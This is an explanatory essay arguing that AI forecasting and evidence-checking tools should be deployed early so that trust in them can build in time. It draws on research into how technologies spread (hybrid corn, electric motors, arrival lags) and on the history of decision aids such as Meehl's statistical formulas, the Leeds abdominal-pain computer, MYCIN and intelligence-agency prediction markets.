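# Adoption Lag and Trust-Building Time as Reasons to Deploy Epistemic AI Early

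## What epistemic AI is and why some want it in use early

Epistemic AI means AI tools meant to improve people's beliefs and decisions ("epistemic" means "relating to knowledge"). Some forecast events, and others check evidence or analyse policy. Most consist of a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, plus software that guides the model through longer research than a chatbot would normally do.

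Since about 2024 a small group of writers on AI safety has argued that governments, AI companies and the public should start using these tools well before the most dangerous period of AI development, even though the tools are still imperfect. Their main reason is that organisations need time to fit a new tool into their work, learn where it goes wrong, and see how its predictions turn out. If that takes years, even an excellent tool introduced during a crisis would come too late for anyone to rely on it.

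### The tools and their users

One kind of epistemic AI is a forecaster, which estimates how likely future events are. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried one from the startup FutureSearch and described the session in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander asked how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. The program sent out subagents, extra copies of the model that each research part of the question. After five minutes it returned a probability of 7%, a short list of reasons and 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival program from the startup Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (a person whose forecasts have repeatedly ranked among the best in scored tournaments) gave 5 to 10%. All three could share the same mistake, and nobody will know until 2040. But a team of human superforecasters would have needed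 weeks and tens of thousands of dollars, so hardly anyone hires them for questions like this.

Evidence checkers assess claims made by other people. On the social network X, users can write a correcting note to a post, and X displays the note if a large share of readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. Bots began writing some of these notes in 2025, and people vote on them in the same way. *Design Sketches* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes extending the system to the whole web. It puts the cost of a machine-written note at roughly 1 to 10 cents per post, which is trivial for anything with thousands of readers.

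The same essay describes a reliability tracker. The software would collect a public figure's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, check each one against primary sources or later events, and combine the results into a score that readers could inspect. Early prototypes exist. *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, from the AI research tool company Elicit, describes the result as a small label that would appear beside a person's name. The label might, for example, describe the person as fairly truthful but prone to overhyping AI developments, based on 300 checked claims.

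Governments are one intended user. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden suggested a non-partisan agency that would use the best available AI to advise on policy. It would be modelled on the Congressional Budget Office, which gives the US Congress figures independent of the president's budget staff. AI companies are another intended user, because they will get the strongest models first and make many of the riskiest choices. The public would mostly benefit indirectly. Forethought points out that weather satellites improve everyone's forecasts even though almost nobody looks at their data.

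### The critical period and the lead time

The critical period is the stretch of AI development in which decisions carry the greatest and least reversible risk. Nobody can date it in advance, and writers define it differently. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra discusses a window in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development (*It's Crunch Time*, The Cognitive Revolution podcast, 2026). Other writers mean the years around the first AI that could do almost all the work humans are paid for. They agree that change would be fast. The careers charity 80,000 Hours warns in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (2025) that AI might compress a century of progress into a decade, so that decisions that once took years would have to be made in months.

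In *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently* (2024), Benjamin Todd gave two examples of what people would have to decide: how likely a given AI system is to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and what releasing it would do to the economy. These are judgement calls, and a company or government might have only days to make them.

Lead time is the total time from a tool's first deployment until decision makers can rely on it to the right degree. This calibrated reliance means using the tool where it is accurate and overriding it where it is not. A ministry that accepts every forecast the tool produces has not reached that point, and neither has one that ignores them all. Lead time is longer than adoption lag, the wait between a tool being available and an organisation using it in earnest, because an organisation can use a tool for years without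 knowing which of its answers to believe.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for early deployment comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Good decisions in the critical period will need epistemic AI.
2. Well-founded reliance on such a tool takes time to build.
3. Nobody can fully compress that time later, when the need becomes urgent.
4. Therefore deployment has to start early, before the critical period and probably before the tools are as good as one would like.

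If the critical period begins at time T and the lead time is L, deployment has to begin by T − L. Suppose, for illustration, that T is the start of 2030. With a lead time of four years, the deadline was the start of 2026. With a lead time of six months, it is mid-2029, and there is little reason to rush a weak tool into use. The case for early deployment therefore depends heavily on the size of L, but its proponents have mostly argued from plausibility rather than from measured delays.

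The need for the tools rests on the view that catastrophes often happen because people misjudge the risks. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden wrote that most of the risk of AI seizing power comes from "unforced errors", because hardly any powerful person wants it to happen but many underestimate the danger. Finnveden's estimate of the probability would fall by more than half if people held well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. This is one person's judgement, but it shows how much the argument depends on that view. One objection is that leaders often ignore good advice they already have. Alexander observed that some policies go ahead even though no expert who has considered them honestly supports them, and asked why adding an AI expert should change that.

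There is less evidence than one might expect that reliance takes time to develop. 80,000 Hours cites COVID-19 vaccines, which arrived only in late 2020 even though scientists had proven the underlying mRNA technology by the mid-2000s. But that was a delay in building and rolling out a product, so we can learn little from it about trust. The example is also evidence against a long lag, because the wait was less than a year once the pandemic created demand.

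Most of the disagreement is about how much adoption and trust-building can be sped up. Cheap AI labour can shorten programming, testing and perhaps staff training, but a record of predictions made in advance can grow only as fast as the predicted events, such as next year's election, take place. As a partial solution, Finnveden suggested testing a model on past events that were not in its training data. It is unclear whether officials would accept such a test in place of a live record.

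The short form of the argument also leaves out an assumption, which is that something carries over from one AI model to the next, such as staff habits, the scoring method or the supplier's reputation. Models change every few months, and the tool a ministry tries in 2026 will not be the one it consults in 2029. If little carries over, trust has to be built again with each new model, and starting early has almost no benefit. Finnveden partly covered this by noting that early work builds a record for the organisation behind a tool as well as for AI in general.

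### Where the argument came from

Many of the ideas go back to Carl Shulman, a researcher who set out a version of them in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Finnveden and Todd both credit him. Todd's version was a business plan in which founders would set up organisations that use AI to improve forecasting and decisions. They would start with ordinary problems such as finance and be ready to turn to the hard questions later.

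In *Project ideas*, from January 2024, Finnveden wrote that trust and reputation can take a long time to build, so anyone who wants people to trust a new kind of epistemic institution many years from now may need to "immediately get it running and start establishing a track record". Whoever fills a niche first might also gain a semi-permanent advantage. Finnveden also argued for starting early because people may agree to trust a method more readily while they do not yet know which side of their disputes it will favour.

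By August 2024 the emphasis had moved to showing the tools to key decision makers. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, Finnveden wanted developers to bring them AI forecasters as soon as the tools performed well, or even earlier, because AI companies and governments that saw the potential early would invest in it early. This essay comes closest to recommending premature deployment, but Finnveden acknowledged that the technology might not yet be good enough to help. Finnveden also guessed that working with governments would involve enough friction that developers should improve their tools elsewhere first.

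In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt shifted the argument to the order in which capabilities arrive. When AI is advancing quickly, speeding up a protective tool by a few months could put it ahead of the danger it protects against. They therefore advised removing the barriers to adoption in advance, by building the interface, solving the privacy problem, earning a reputation and preparing key institutions, so that the tool can go into use as soon as the underlying models are capable enough. This proposal is milder than Finnveden's because much of it doesn't require anyone to act on a weak tool's advice.

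### From building tools to getting people to trust them

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) argues that the main constraint on these tools two years earlier was the quality of the models, and that it is now the effort put into building good products on top of them. As AI takes over more of the research and programming, the paper expects this constraint to ease too, so that anyone with a large enough computing budget will be able to build strong tools quickly. It expects computing power to be scarce then, along with adoption, trust, and ways to check answers that can't quickly be tested against reality.

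If this is right, the time users take to adopt a tool becomes more important as AI improves. Suppose a tool today takes two years to build and two more to earn its users' reliance. If AI cuts the building time to a month, earning that reliance accounts for nearly all of the delay. For applications where adoption is the main obstacle, Forethought recommends getting early versions into use "even if they're not yet very good", to build familiarity and learn from real users.

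Forecasting already fits the pattern fairly well. In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus beat a team of bots by 20 points per question. In the summer of 2026, the professionals' lead over the ten best bots was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). That September, an AI won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own ongoing test in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

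Good Judgment disputed that verdict in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the institute was comparing the newest AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. The complaint about the old baseline is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells the forecasts of human superforecasters. The dispute is also a small example of the delay at issue, since experts still disagreed about what the scores showed after they were available.

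Quality still matters, though, and it matters most for the questions that the critical period will raise. A government deciding whether to regulate wants a conditional forecast, which compares what would happen if it regulated with what would happen if it didn't. As Alexander reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones, and its experts thought that AI still trailed the best humans on them. The best forecasters, both human and AI, have also underestimated AI progress every year. A ministry that learned to trust a forecaster on elections would therefore have learned little about whether to trust it on AI.

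### Three ways to resist the argument

One objection to early deployment is that language models are spreading fast enough on their own, so decision makers will already be comfortable with such tools when they need them. Another is that waiting yields better tools, because each generation of models makes much of the special-purpose software built for the previous one obsolete. A third is that early failure destroys trust. If a forecasting tool's errors embarrass a minister in 2026, the ministry could reject a far better tool in 2029.

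There is an opposite danger as well, trust lock-in, in which a mediocre early tool keeps its users' trust after better ones appear.

### The parts of lead time

None of these disputes can be settled for lead time as a whole, because it consists of several delays with different causes. Some of them can run side by side, so the total may be shorter than their sum:

- **Diffusion:** the tool spreads through the population of possible users, and those users go from trying it to doing a good part of their work with it.
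- **Integration:** an organisation that has bought the tool gets it through its security, legal and working procedures and into actual decisions.
- **Learning the failure modes:** users discover the recurring conditions under which the tool goes wrong.
- **Building a scored track record:** the tool makes predictions in advance, the events happen, and someone grades the results.
- **Turning the record into reliance:** leaders and the public come to know the record, believe it and act on it.

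## What research on the spread of technology says about delay

Since the 1950s, economists have measured how long technologies take to spread. They have studied seed corn, electric motors, telephones and dozens of others, and found delays ranging from a couple of years to more than a century. None of these technologies is much like an AI forecaster, so their delays shouldn't be used as estimates for one. The studies are more useful for showing why some delays were long and others short.

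### The S-shaped curve

A graph of the share of possible users who have adopted a technology usually looks like a stretched S. A few people adopt early, then many do so in quick succession, and the last ones trickle in. The standard formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

P is the share using the technology at time t, and K is the ceiling, the share that will ever use it. The number b sets the speed of adoption, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. The growth rate is bP(1 − P/K), so it depends on both how many people already use the technology and how many will still adopt it.

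Rearranging the formula gives ln(P/(K − P)) = a + bt, so the left side grows by b each year. It equals ln(1/9) when adoption is at 10% of the ceiling and ln 9 at 90%, a difference of ln 81, or about 4.4. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes about 4.4/b years, which is 4.4 years if b = 1 and 11 years if b = 0.4. This calculation leaves out the time before adoption reaches 10%, which can be longer than all the rest.

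*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, describes the two main explanations for the S shape. One is contagion, in which each user shows others that the technology works, leading more people to adopt it. The other is that users differ in size, skill or budget, and each adopts when the technology becomes good or cheap enough for them.

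The case for early deployment is much stronger if adoption spreads by contagion, because starting a year later would then delay widespread adoption by roughly a year. If ministries are instead waiting for a forecaster that is good enough for their purposes, giving them a weak one early achieves little. The same curve fits both explanations, so we can't tell from a good fit which one is true.

### Hybrid corn

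The classic study is about seed. Hybrid corn comes from crossing inbred lines of the plant. It yields more than ordinary corn, but farmers have to buy new seed every year because the next generation loses the advantage. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches took yearly figures for the share of corn land planted with hybrids in 31 US states and 132 smaller districts, and fitted a logistic curve to each. This reduced the whole history to three numbers per place: the origin (the date when hybrids reached 10% of their ceiling), the slope b and the ceiling K. Three of the states show how widely they varied:

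| State | Origin | Slope b | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Arkansas | 1941 | 0.41 | 10.7 | 78% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

Griliches distinguished the delay before suitable seed went on sale from the delay caused by farmers' hesitation once they could buy it. Southern farmers seemed slow to adopt hybrid corn because nobody sold a hybrid suited to southern conditions until the mid-1940s. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and seed companies went first to the places where they expected the largest market. Epistemic AI could face a similar delay in supply. A general model becomes available to everyone on the same day, but a version that can work with a ministry's confidential files may come much later, after suppliers have served richer customers.

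Once seed was available, the main driver of speed was profit. Griliches measured it by the yield advantage in bushels per acre and the average corn acreage of a farm. Together these explained between 57% and 69% of the variation in slopes, depending on the version of the analysis. An index of farmers' living standards added nothing significant. Higher profit sped up adoption partly because people respond faster to a bigger reward, and partly because a large difference takes less time to notice. Griliches (1960) reported in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that farmers doubted the new corn was any good, and almost none of them planted all their land with it the first time. They tried it on a small part of the farm and waited for the harvest.

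The economic historian Richard Sutch disputed Griliches's claim about profit. In *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* (2008), Sutch reviewed field trials from 1926 to 1933 and found that hybrids yielded about 9% more than ordinary corn, well short of the 15 to 20% that Griliches had assumed. For a typical Iowa farmer, this meant less than four extra bushels per acre. Seed cost about $3 per acre and corn sold for 32 cents a bushel, so the farmer needed about nine extra bushels to cover the seed. But 32 cents was the lowest price of the Depression, and at the late-1920s price of 80 cents, four bushels would have been enough. Still, many early adopters seem to have bought hybrids before the benefit was clear.

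Sutch argues that marketing, and then a drought, persuaded farmers to switch to hybrid corn. Henry A. Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company, became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933 and used the department to promote hybrids. The company gave reluctant farmers seed for half their land in return for half of the extra crop. During the drought of 1936, hybrids in many parts of Iowa yielded about twice as much as ordinary corn on the same farm. The next year, the hybrid share of Iowa's corn land rose by 21 percentage points.

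For epistemic AI, this is probably the most encouraging episode in the diffusion literature. The drought persuaded farmers very quickly, but only because they already had a few rows of hybrid corn growing beside the old kind. Without those trials, they would have lost the crop and learned nothing about seed. The good outcome also depended on hybrids improving afterwards, which they did, partly because seed companies spent their new income on research. If hybrids hadn't improved, we might now remember Wallace's campaign as a scandal.

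### Why a reasoning tool is hard to judge

The sociologist Everett Rogers, in *Diffusion of Innovations*, named five attributes that help a new technology spread. A tool that helps people reason does well on some of them and badly on others.

- Relative advantage is how much better the new thing seems than what people already use. An AI forecaster is obviously cheaper and faster than a panel of experts. Its advantage in accuracy may be a few percentage points, if there is one.
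- Compatibility is the fit with existing habits and values. Many farmers took pride in choosing seed from their own crop, and hybrids made that skill worthless. An analyst whose career rests on good judgement could feel the same about a program that produces a probability in five minutes.
- Complexity slows adoption. Typing a question is easy, but deciding what to do with an answer of 7%, or checking the 212 sources behind it, is not.
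- Trialability is the ease of trying something on a small scale. Here epistemic AI does extremely well, because an office can put a few questions to a forecaster for the price of lunch and ignore the answers.
- Observability is how easily people can see the results. Here it does very badly. A farmer could compare two rows of corn at harvest. A minister who follows a forecast and avoids a disaster sees only that nothing happened, and a forecast of 7% isn't wrong just because the event occurs.

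Low observability also weakens relative advantage, since people can't credit a tool for accuracy they haven't seen. They can see that it is fast, so a ministry might adopt a forecasting tool to save time and come to rely on it without ever learning whether it is accurate.

### Electric motors and the J-curve

Even when everyone agrees that a technology works, its benefits can arrive decades after its first users. The best-known example comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 article by Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. To explain why productivity grew slowly while computers seemed to be everywhere, David compared computers with electric motors. The lightbulb dates from 1879. In 1900, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from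 the newsletter Faster, Please! The motors' share took about two more decades to pass half, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's article.

Buying an electric motor was easier than reorganizing a factory to use it well. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, and the machines that needed the most power had to stand near it. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else, and productivity barely improved, according to an article on History News Network. The large gains came when firms rebuilt their factories on a single floor, arranged the machines in the order of the work and gave each worker a separate motor. Workers could start and stop their own machines, so they needed more training and different contracts. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, trace the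 marked acceleration of American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this new kind of factory.

A government that adds an AI forecast to the last page of an otherwise unchanged briefing is like the factory owner who replaced only the engine. To get much out of AI forecasts, officials might have to ask for a separate one for each policy option before they choose.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) modeled this kind of history in *The Productivity J-Curve*. When a firm adopts a technology with very broad uses, it has to redesign its procedures, train people and write software. This work creates something valuable that accountants mostly don't record as an asset. For example, a retailer might move staff from ordinary work to building an online ordering system and teaching customers to use it. Its recorded output falls while its wage bill stays the same, so it looks less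 productive. A few years later the system brings in sales, with no recorded investment to explain them, so the retailer looks more productive. Measured productivity therefore first falls below the true level and then rises above it, in the shape of a J.

For a single type of equipment, the error in the growth rate is:

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Here z is the price of a unit of equipment and λ is its value to the firm once it is installed and working. The first bracket is therefore the hidden investment that goes with each dollar of visible investment. The second is visible investment as a share of output, and the third is the growth rate of investment minus the growth rate of the existing stock. Suppose each dollar of software needs two dollars of hidden investment, and software spending is 2% of output and grows by 25% a year while the stock grows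 by 10%. Measured growth would then be too low by 2 × 0.02 × 0.15, or 0.6 percentage points a year. Once the stock grows faster than investment, measured growth is too high instead.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimated that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure when hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software is counted.

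The J-curve describes an error in the statistics. It doesn't show that adopting a technology makes a firm worse off, or that the hidden work must take a certain number of years. But the model assumes that the faster a firm invests, the more output it loses with each extra unit of investment, and this bears directly on early deployment. If this disruption rose with the square of the speed, doing four years of reorganisation in one year would lose four times as much output in total. Moving that fast would still be possible, and a government facing a catastrophe might willingly accept the loss.

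Latecomers can also copy what earlier adopters learned. A firm that built a factory in 1925 didn't have to spend forty years discovering the right layout, because other firms had already done so. If a few hedge funds and AI companies learn how to organise decisions around a forecaster, ministries could copy much of what they learn, though each ministry would still have to find out which of its own staff misread probabilities. This history therefore supports early deployment in some organisations more strongly than early deployment in all of them.

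### How long technologies take to arrive

Corn and motors are single cases from one country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The lags varied widely. In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) reported an average of 47 years with a standard deviation of 39.

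Comin and Hobijn use "adoption lag" to mean the time between a technology's invention anywhere in the world and its arrival in a given country. "Arrival lag" is a safer name here, because "adoption lag" could be confused with the time an organisation takes to start seriously using a tool that is already available.

Arrival lags have shortened a great deal. Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies, including some recent ones, and estimated these averages:

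| Technology | Year of invention | Average arrival lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Across all 31 technologies, the adoption lag is about 1.1% shorter for each year later the invention came, which halves it roughly every 62 years. Comin and Hobijn found this acceleration throughout the two centuries, so it began long before computers.

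Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fitted a trend to a set of consumer technologies and found that the time to reach 70% of American households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. ChatGPT has spread much faster than the trend would predict. But the time to reach the first 10% hardly changed over the century. The sample is small, so this may not mean much. If it holds up, though, the general acceleration is less reassuring for a tool aimed at a handful of governments and companies, because the first few users matter most for such a tool.

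### Arrival and depth of use

A country with a single telephone exchange has telephones but may use them very little, so economists measure use by quantities such as calls made or electricity generated, relative to the size of the economy. Plotted over time, the curves for different countries have roughly the same shape but are shifted horizontally and vertically, as *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* illustrates with landline calls in six countries. The horizontal shift reflects when the technology arrived, and the vertical shift reflects depth of use, meaning how much of the relevant work people do with it.

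A country may have few phone calls because the telephone arrived late or because people there use it little. The bend in the curve of use over time helps to distinguish the two. In the model behind these studies, use grows very quickly just after a technology arrives and then settles into steadier growth. A country with low use is therefore probably a late starter if use is still climbing steeply, and a light user if growth is steady.

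The logistic curve fits the share of people who use a technology at all, but Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that it no longer fits once the data include how much each person uses it. Knowing when 90% of ministries will have an AI forecaster therefore doesn't let us predict when they will do most of their forecasting with one.

Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies while falling further behind in how much they used them. For example, in figures from Fink and colleagues, the internet took only six years to arrive on average, but the depth of its use in developing economies was about 44% of that in advanced ones, compared with 53% for all technologies together.

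The data for mobile networks count the people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. This is closer to a measure of arrival than of depth, so the 4G figure for developing economies, 135% of the advanced level, is weak evidence against the pattern. Treating it as a measure of depth would be like judging a ministry's use of AI by the number of licences it has bought.

### How far the history applies to epistemic AI

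The samples contain almost no failures. Fink and colleagues, following earlier work, restricted theirs to major technologies that both rich and poor countries took up widely. Epoch AI kept only products that eventually reached 70% of households, and acknowledged the resulting bias. A new forecasting tool may never be widely adopted. If half of all such tools earned their users' reliance after four years and the other half never did, a study of the successes would report a lead time of four years. But a government that bought one tool four years before the critical period would have only an even chance of being able to rely on it in time. This is a reason to try several tools early and to be sceptical of any plan that depends on one.

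Recent lags also look shorter than they are, because the average leaves out countries that haven't adopted the technology yet. Data that end in 2023 can't include a thirty-year delay for a technology from 2009, so the two-year lag for 4G isn't a reliable forecast for the next technology. This bias doesn't explain the long decline in lags among older inventions, since even their slowest adopters had plenty of time to adopt them before the data ended.

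Other differences suggest that the historical delays overestimate how long software will take to spread. Electrification needed power stations, cables and new buildings, and a firm with a working steam-powered factory had good reason to keep using it. An office can start using an AI forecaster through a web browser. A study cited by Griliches gives some evidence that this matters. It found that industrial innovations such as diesel locomotives spread faster when they were more profitable and needed less initial investment.

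Hybrid corn needed little equipment at first, and farmers could try it for a few dollars an acre. Iowa still took about ten years to get from the first commercial sales to 10% of its corn land, and over four more to reach 90%. A large part of that delay came from having one harvest a year, which gave farmers only one chance a year to compare the seeds. An AI forecaster can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon, so its users could learn how reliable it is much faster than the farmers learned about the seeds, if the questions resolve within weeks. They would have fewer chances to learn than the farmers did if the questions take years to resolve.

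The historical studies probably differ most from the case for early deployment in who has to adopt the technology. Most of the studies follow millions of farmers, households or firms, while the case for early deployment concerns perhaps a few dozen institutions, mainly AI companies and parts of a few governments. In a group of ten, "10% adoption" means that one institution has adopted, and the group's average speed is little help in predicting whether the institution that matters will be first or last. A single leader could order the whole staff to use a tool tomorrow, or forbid it after one embarrassing mistake.

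Those institutions also differ in what they stand to gain. Griliches's farmers kept the profit from a better harvest, and a trading firm keeps the profit from a better forecast. A ministry doesn't earn more when its predictions improve, and its officials may suffer more for an error made with a new tool than for the same error made in the usual way. If profit speeds adoption as strongly as it did for corn, AI companies and financial firms should adopt good forecasters within a few years without any special effort. A long delay is most likely in governments, so a campaign to start early could change the most there.

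## How earlier decision aids were taken up or ignored

The closest precedents for an AI forecaster are older decision aids, formal methods for advising a person who still makes the decision. Several matched or beat experienced professionals in tests decades ago. Some became so routine that people barely notice them, while others almost vanished within a few years. Differences in accuracy don't explain very well which ones lasted.

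### Statistical formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about twenty studies that had made the same predictions in two ways. An experienced professional read a file and judged, for example, whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole, and a clerk put a few facts from the file into an equation. The equation nearly always did at least as well. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reported the same pattern across 136 such comparisons.

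Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) then combined the studies statistically in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than professionals on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Professionals did better in no more than 5%, according to a later preface to Meehl's book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In roughly half of the studies, then, the two were about equally accurate. The formula is still preferable in those cases, because a clerk can apply it and costs less than a psychologist. But the typical gain in accuracy is smaller than the fame of the result might suggest.

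There is a simple reason why a person rarely wins this contest. Call the facts in the file x and the possible outcomes y. For each combination of facts, past cases show how often each outcome followed, and the best rule picks the most frequent one. Its average accuracy is:

Σ P(x) × max_y P(y | x)

Nobody who sees only x can do better on average than by predicting the most frequent outcome for that x. A person can do better only by knowing something that isn't in x. In Meehl's example, a man's habits make it very likely that he will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg.

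Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that the advantage of statistical formulas over human judgment depends heavily on the setting. There must be few possible outcomes, the data must be machine-readable, and performance must be scored as an average over many cases. A real formula also needs enough past cases to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

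Where those conditions hold, even a crude formula works. Twenty-five years after Meehl's book, Robyn Dawes argued in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) that giving every relevant fact equal weight was enough to beat clinical intuition. A clinic could have made its own formula in an afternoon, but few did. Dawes spent part of the article answering technical, psychological and ethical objections. In 1996 Grove and Meehl were still trying to explain the resistance, and the possible reasons they gave included fear of losing work and a feeling that equations dehumanise people.

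Most clinical psychologists still make predictions informally rather than with formulas. Formulas are more widely used in parts of medicine where official guidelines tell doctors to calculate a score, such as one for the risk of stroke in a patient with an irregular heartbeat.

### The computer that diagnosed abdominal pain

In 1971 the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues tried out a computer on patients who arrived at Leeds General Infirmary with sudden abdominal pain. Doctors have to work out quickly whether such a patient has appendicitis, which needs an operation, or a pain that will pass. A doctor recorded the symptoms on a form, and the program compared them with records of earlier patients, using Bayes's theorem:

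P(disease | symptoms) ∝ P(disease) × P(symptom 1 | disease) × P(symptom 2 | disease) × …

The program started from how common each disease was, then multiplied by how often people with that disease had each symptom. Over eleven months and 304 patients, its leading diagnosis was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. The team withheld the output from the doctors so it couldn't affect treatment, an arrangement now called shadow deployment.

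Eight British centres then tried the program, in a study involving more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported that the first doctor to see a patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the system arrived and 65.3% afterwards. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, though possibly by chance. The hardware cost £2,500 per centre, and 94% of the doctors who answered a survey wanted the system to be more widely available.

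At four of the centres, the researchers gave different groups of doctors different parts of the package. Paper forms alone raised accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%, and adding the computer raised it to 64.8%, so the form contributed more of the gain than the computer did. When doctors also received feedback on their own results, every hospital averaged at least 68%. A good form makes a tired junior doctor ask all the relevant questions, which helps even if nobody enters the answers into a computer.

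In 1987, seven health districts in north-west England introduced the system, and after a year only two still used it routinely. According to interviews with the people involved, published as *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993), this happened because senior doctors didn't support it, junior doctors disliked it, and there weren't enough clerical staff. The eight-centre trial had avoided the staffing problem because research assistants ran the computer for about 30% of the patients whose doctors were supposed to consult it.

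Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, thought there were better reasons to lose interest. Sutton found the earlier trials badly designed and the program less accurate than doctors, and credited much of the improvement in care to the forms and feedback. The same year, in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Sutton reported a test on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48 to 59% of them, an amended version in 56 to 62%, and the doctors in 65%.

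A program that beat senior doctors by 12 points in Leeds was thus worse than ordinary doctors in Scotland. This may be partly because it depended on what the examining doctor entered. Adams and colleagues noted that the early work used registrars, who had several years' experience, while their own trial used more junior doctors. Whatever the cause, a hospital would have been wrong to trust the Leeds figures. Many other decision tools for abdominal pain have since appeared, but a later review by Liu, Wyatt and colleagues noted that there was still no consensus on whether they were suitable for clinical use.

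### MYCIN

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Its roughly 450 rules linked a patient's symptoms and test results to the organisms that might be responsible. Most of the knowledge in the rules came from infectious disease specialists.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave ten difficult meningitis cases to the MYCIN program, five Stanford specialists and three less experienced people, and added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside experts then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written ten of them. The experts rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, compared with an average of 55.5% for the specialists. The best specialist reached 62.5%, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN. MYCIN seems to have been about as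 good as the specialists, although ten cases are very few.

By the time this result appeared, the team had stopped developing the medical rules, and nobody ever tested MYCIN on a hospital ward. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the team's book about the project, explains why. Doctors had to type in data that other computers in the same building already held. The software needed machines that hospitals didn't have. Medical funders wanted a finished product, and after three years only the funders of AI research were still paying. The doctors closest to the project worked at a teaching hospital, and either didn't need help with antibiotics or didn't want it. The team had assumed that a good enough program would spread by itself, an assumption they later called naive.

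No practising doctor had the chance to refuse MYCIN, although people often cite it as an accurate system that doctors refused to use. It failed before reaching them because nobody paid to turn the research program into a product.

### Forecasting inside the US intelligence agencies

The nearest precedent for epistemic AI in government is a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 60 cents, the traders put the chance at about 60%. In 2010 the US intelligence agencies launched a prediction market on their classified network, using points instead of money. Over the next decade about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on it. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals about what became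 of the forecasts. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market.

The agencies' research arm, IARPA, also ran a forecasting tournament from 2010 to 2015. Its organisers chose five teams from universities and industry, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*, written by researchers who took part. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, trained volunteers, put them in groups, and gave extra weight to the forecasts of those with the best records. The agencies circulated the team's training material to their analysts, but none of the 25 interviewees knew of any attempt to include forecasts made this way in a finished report.

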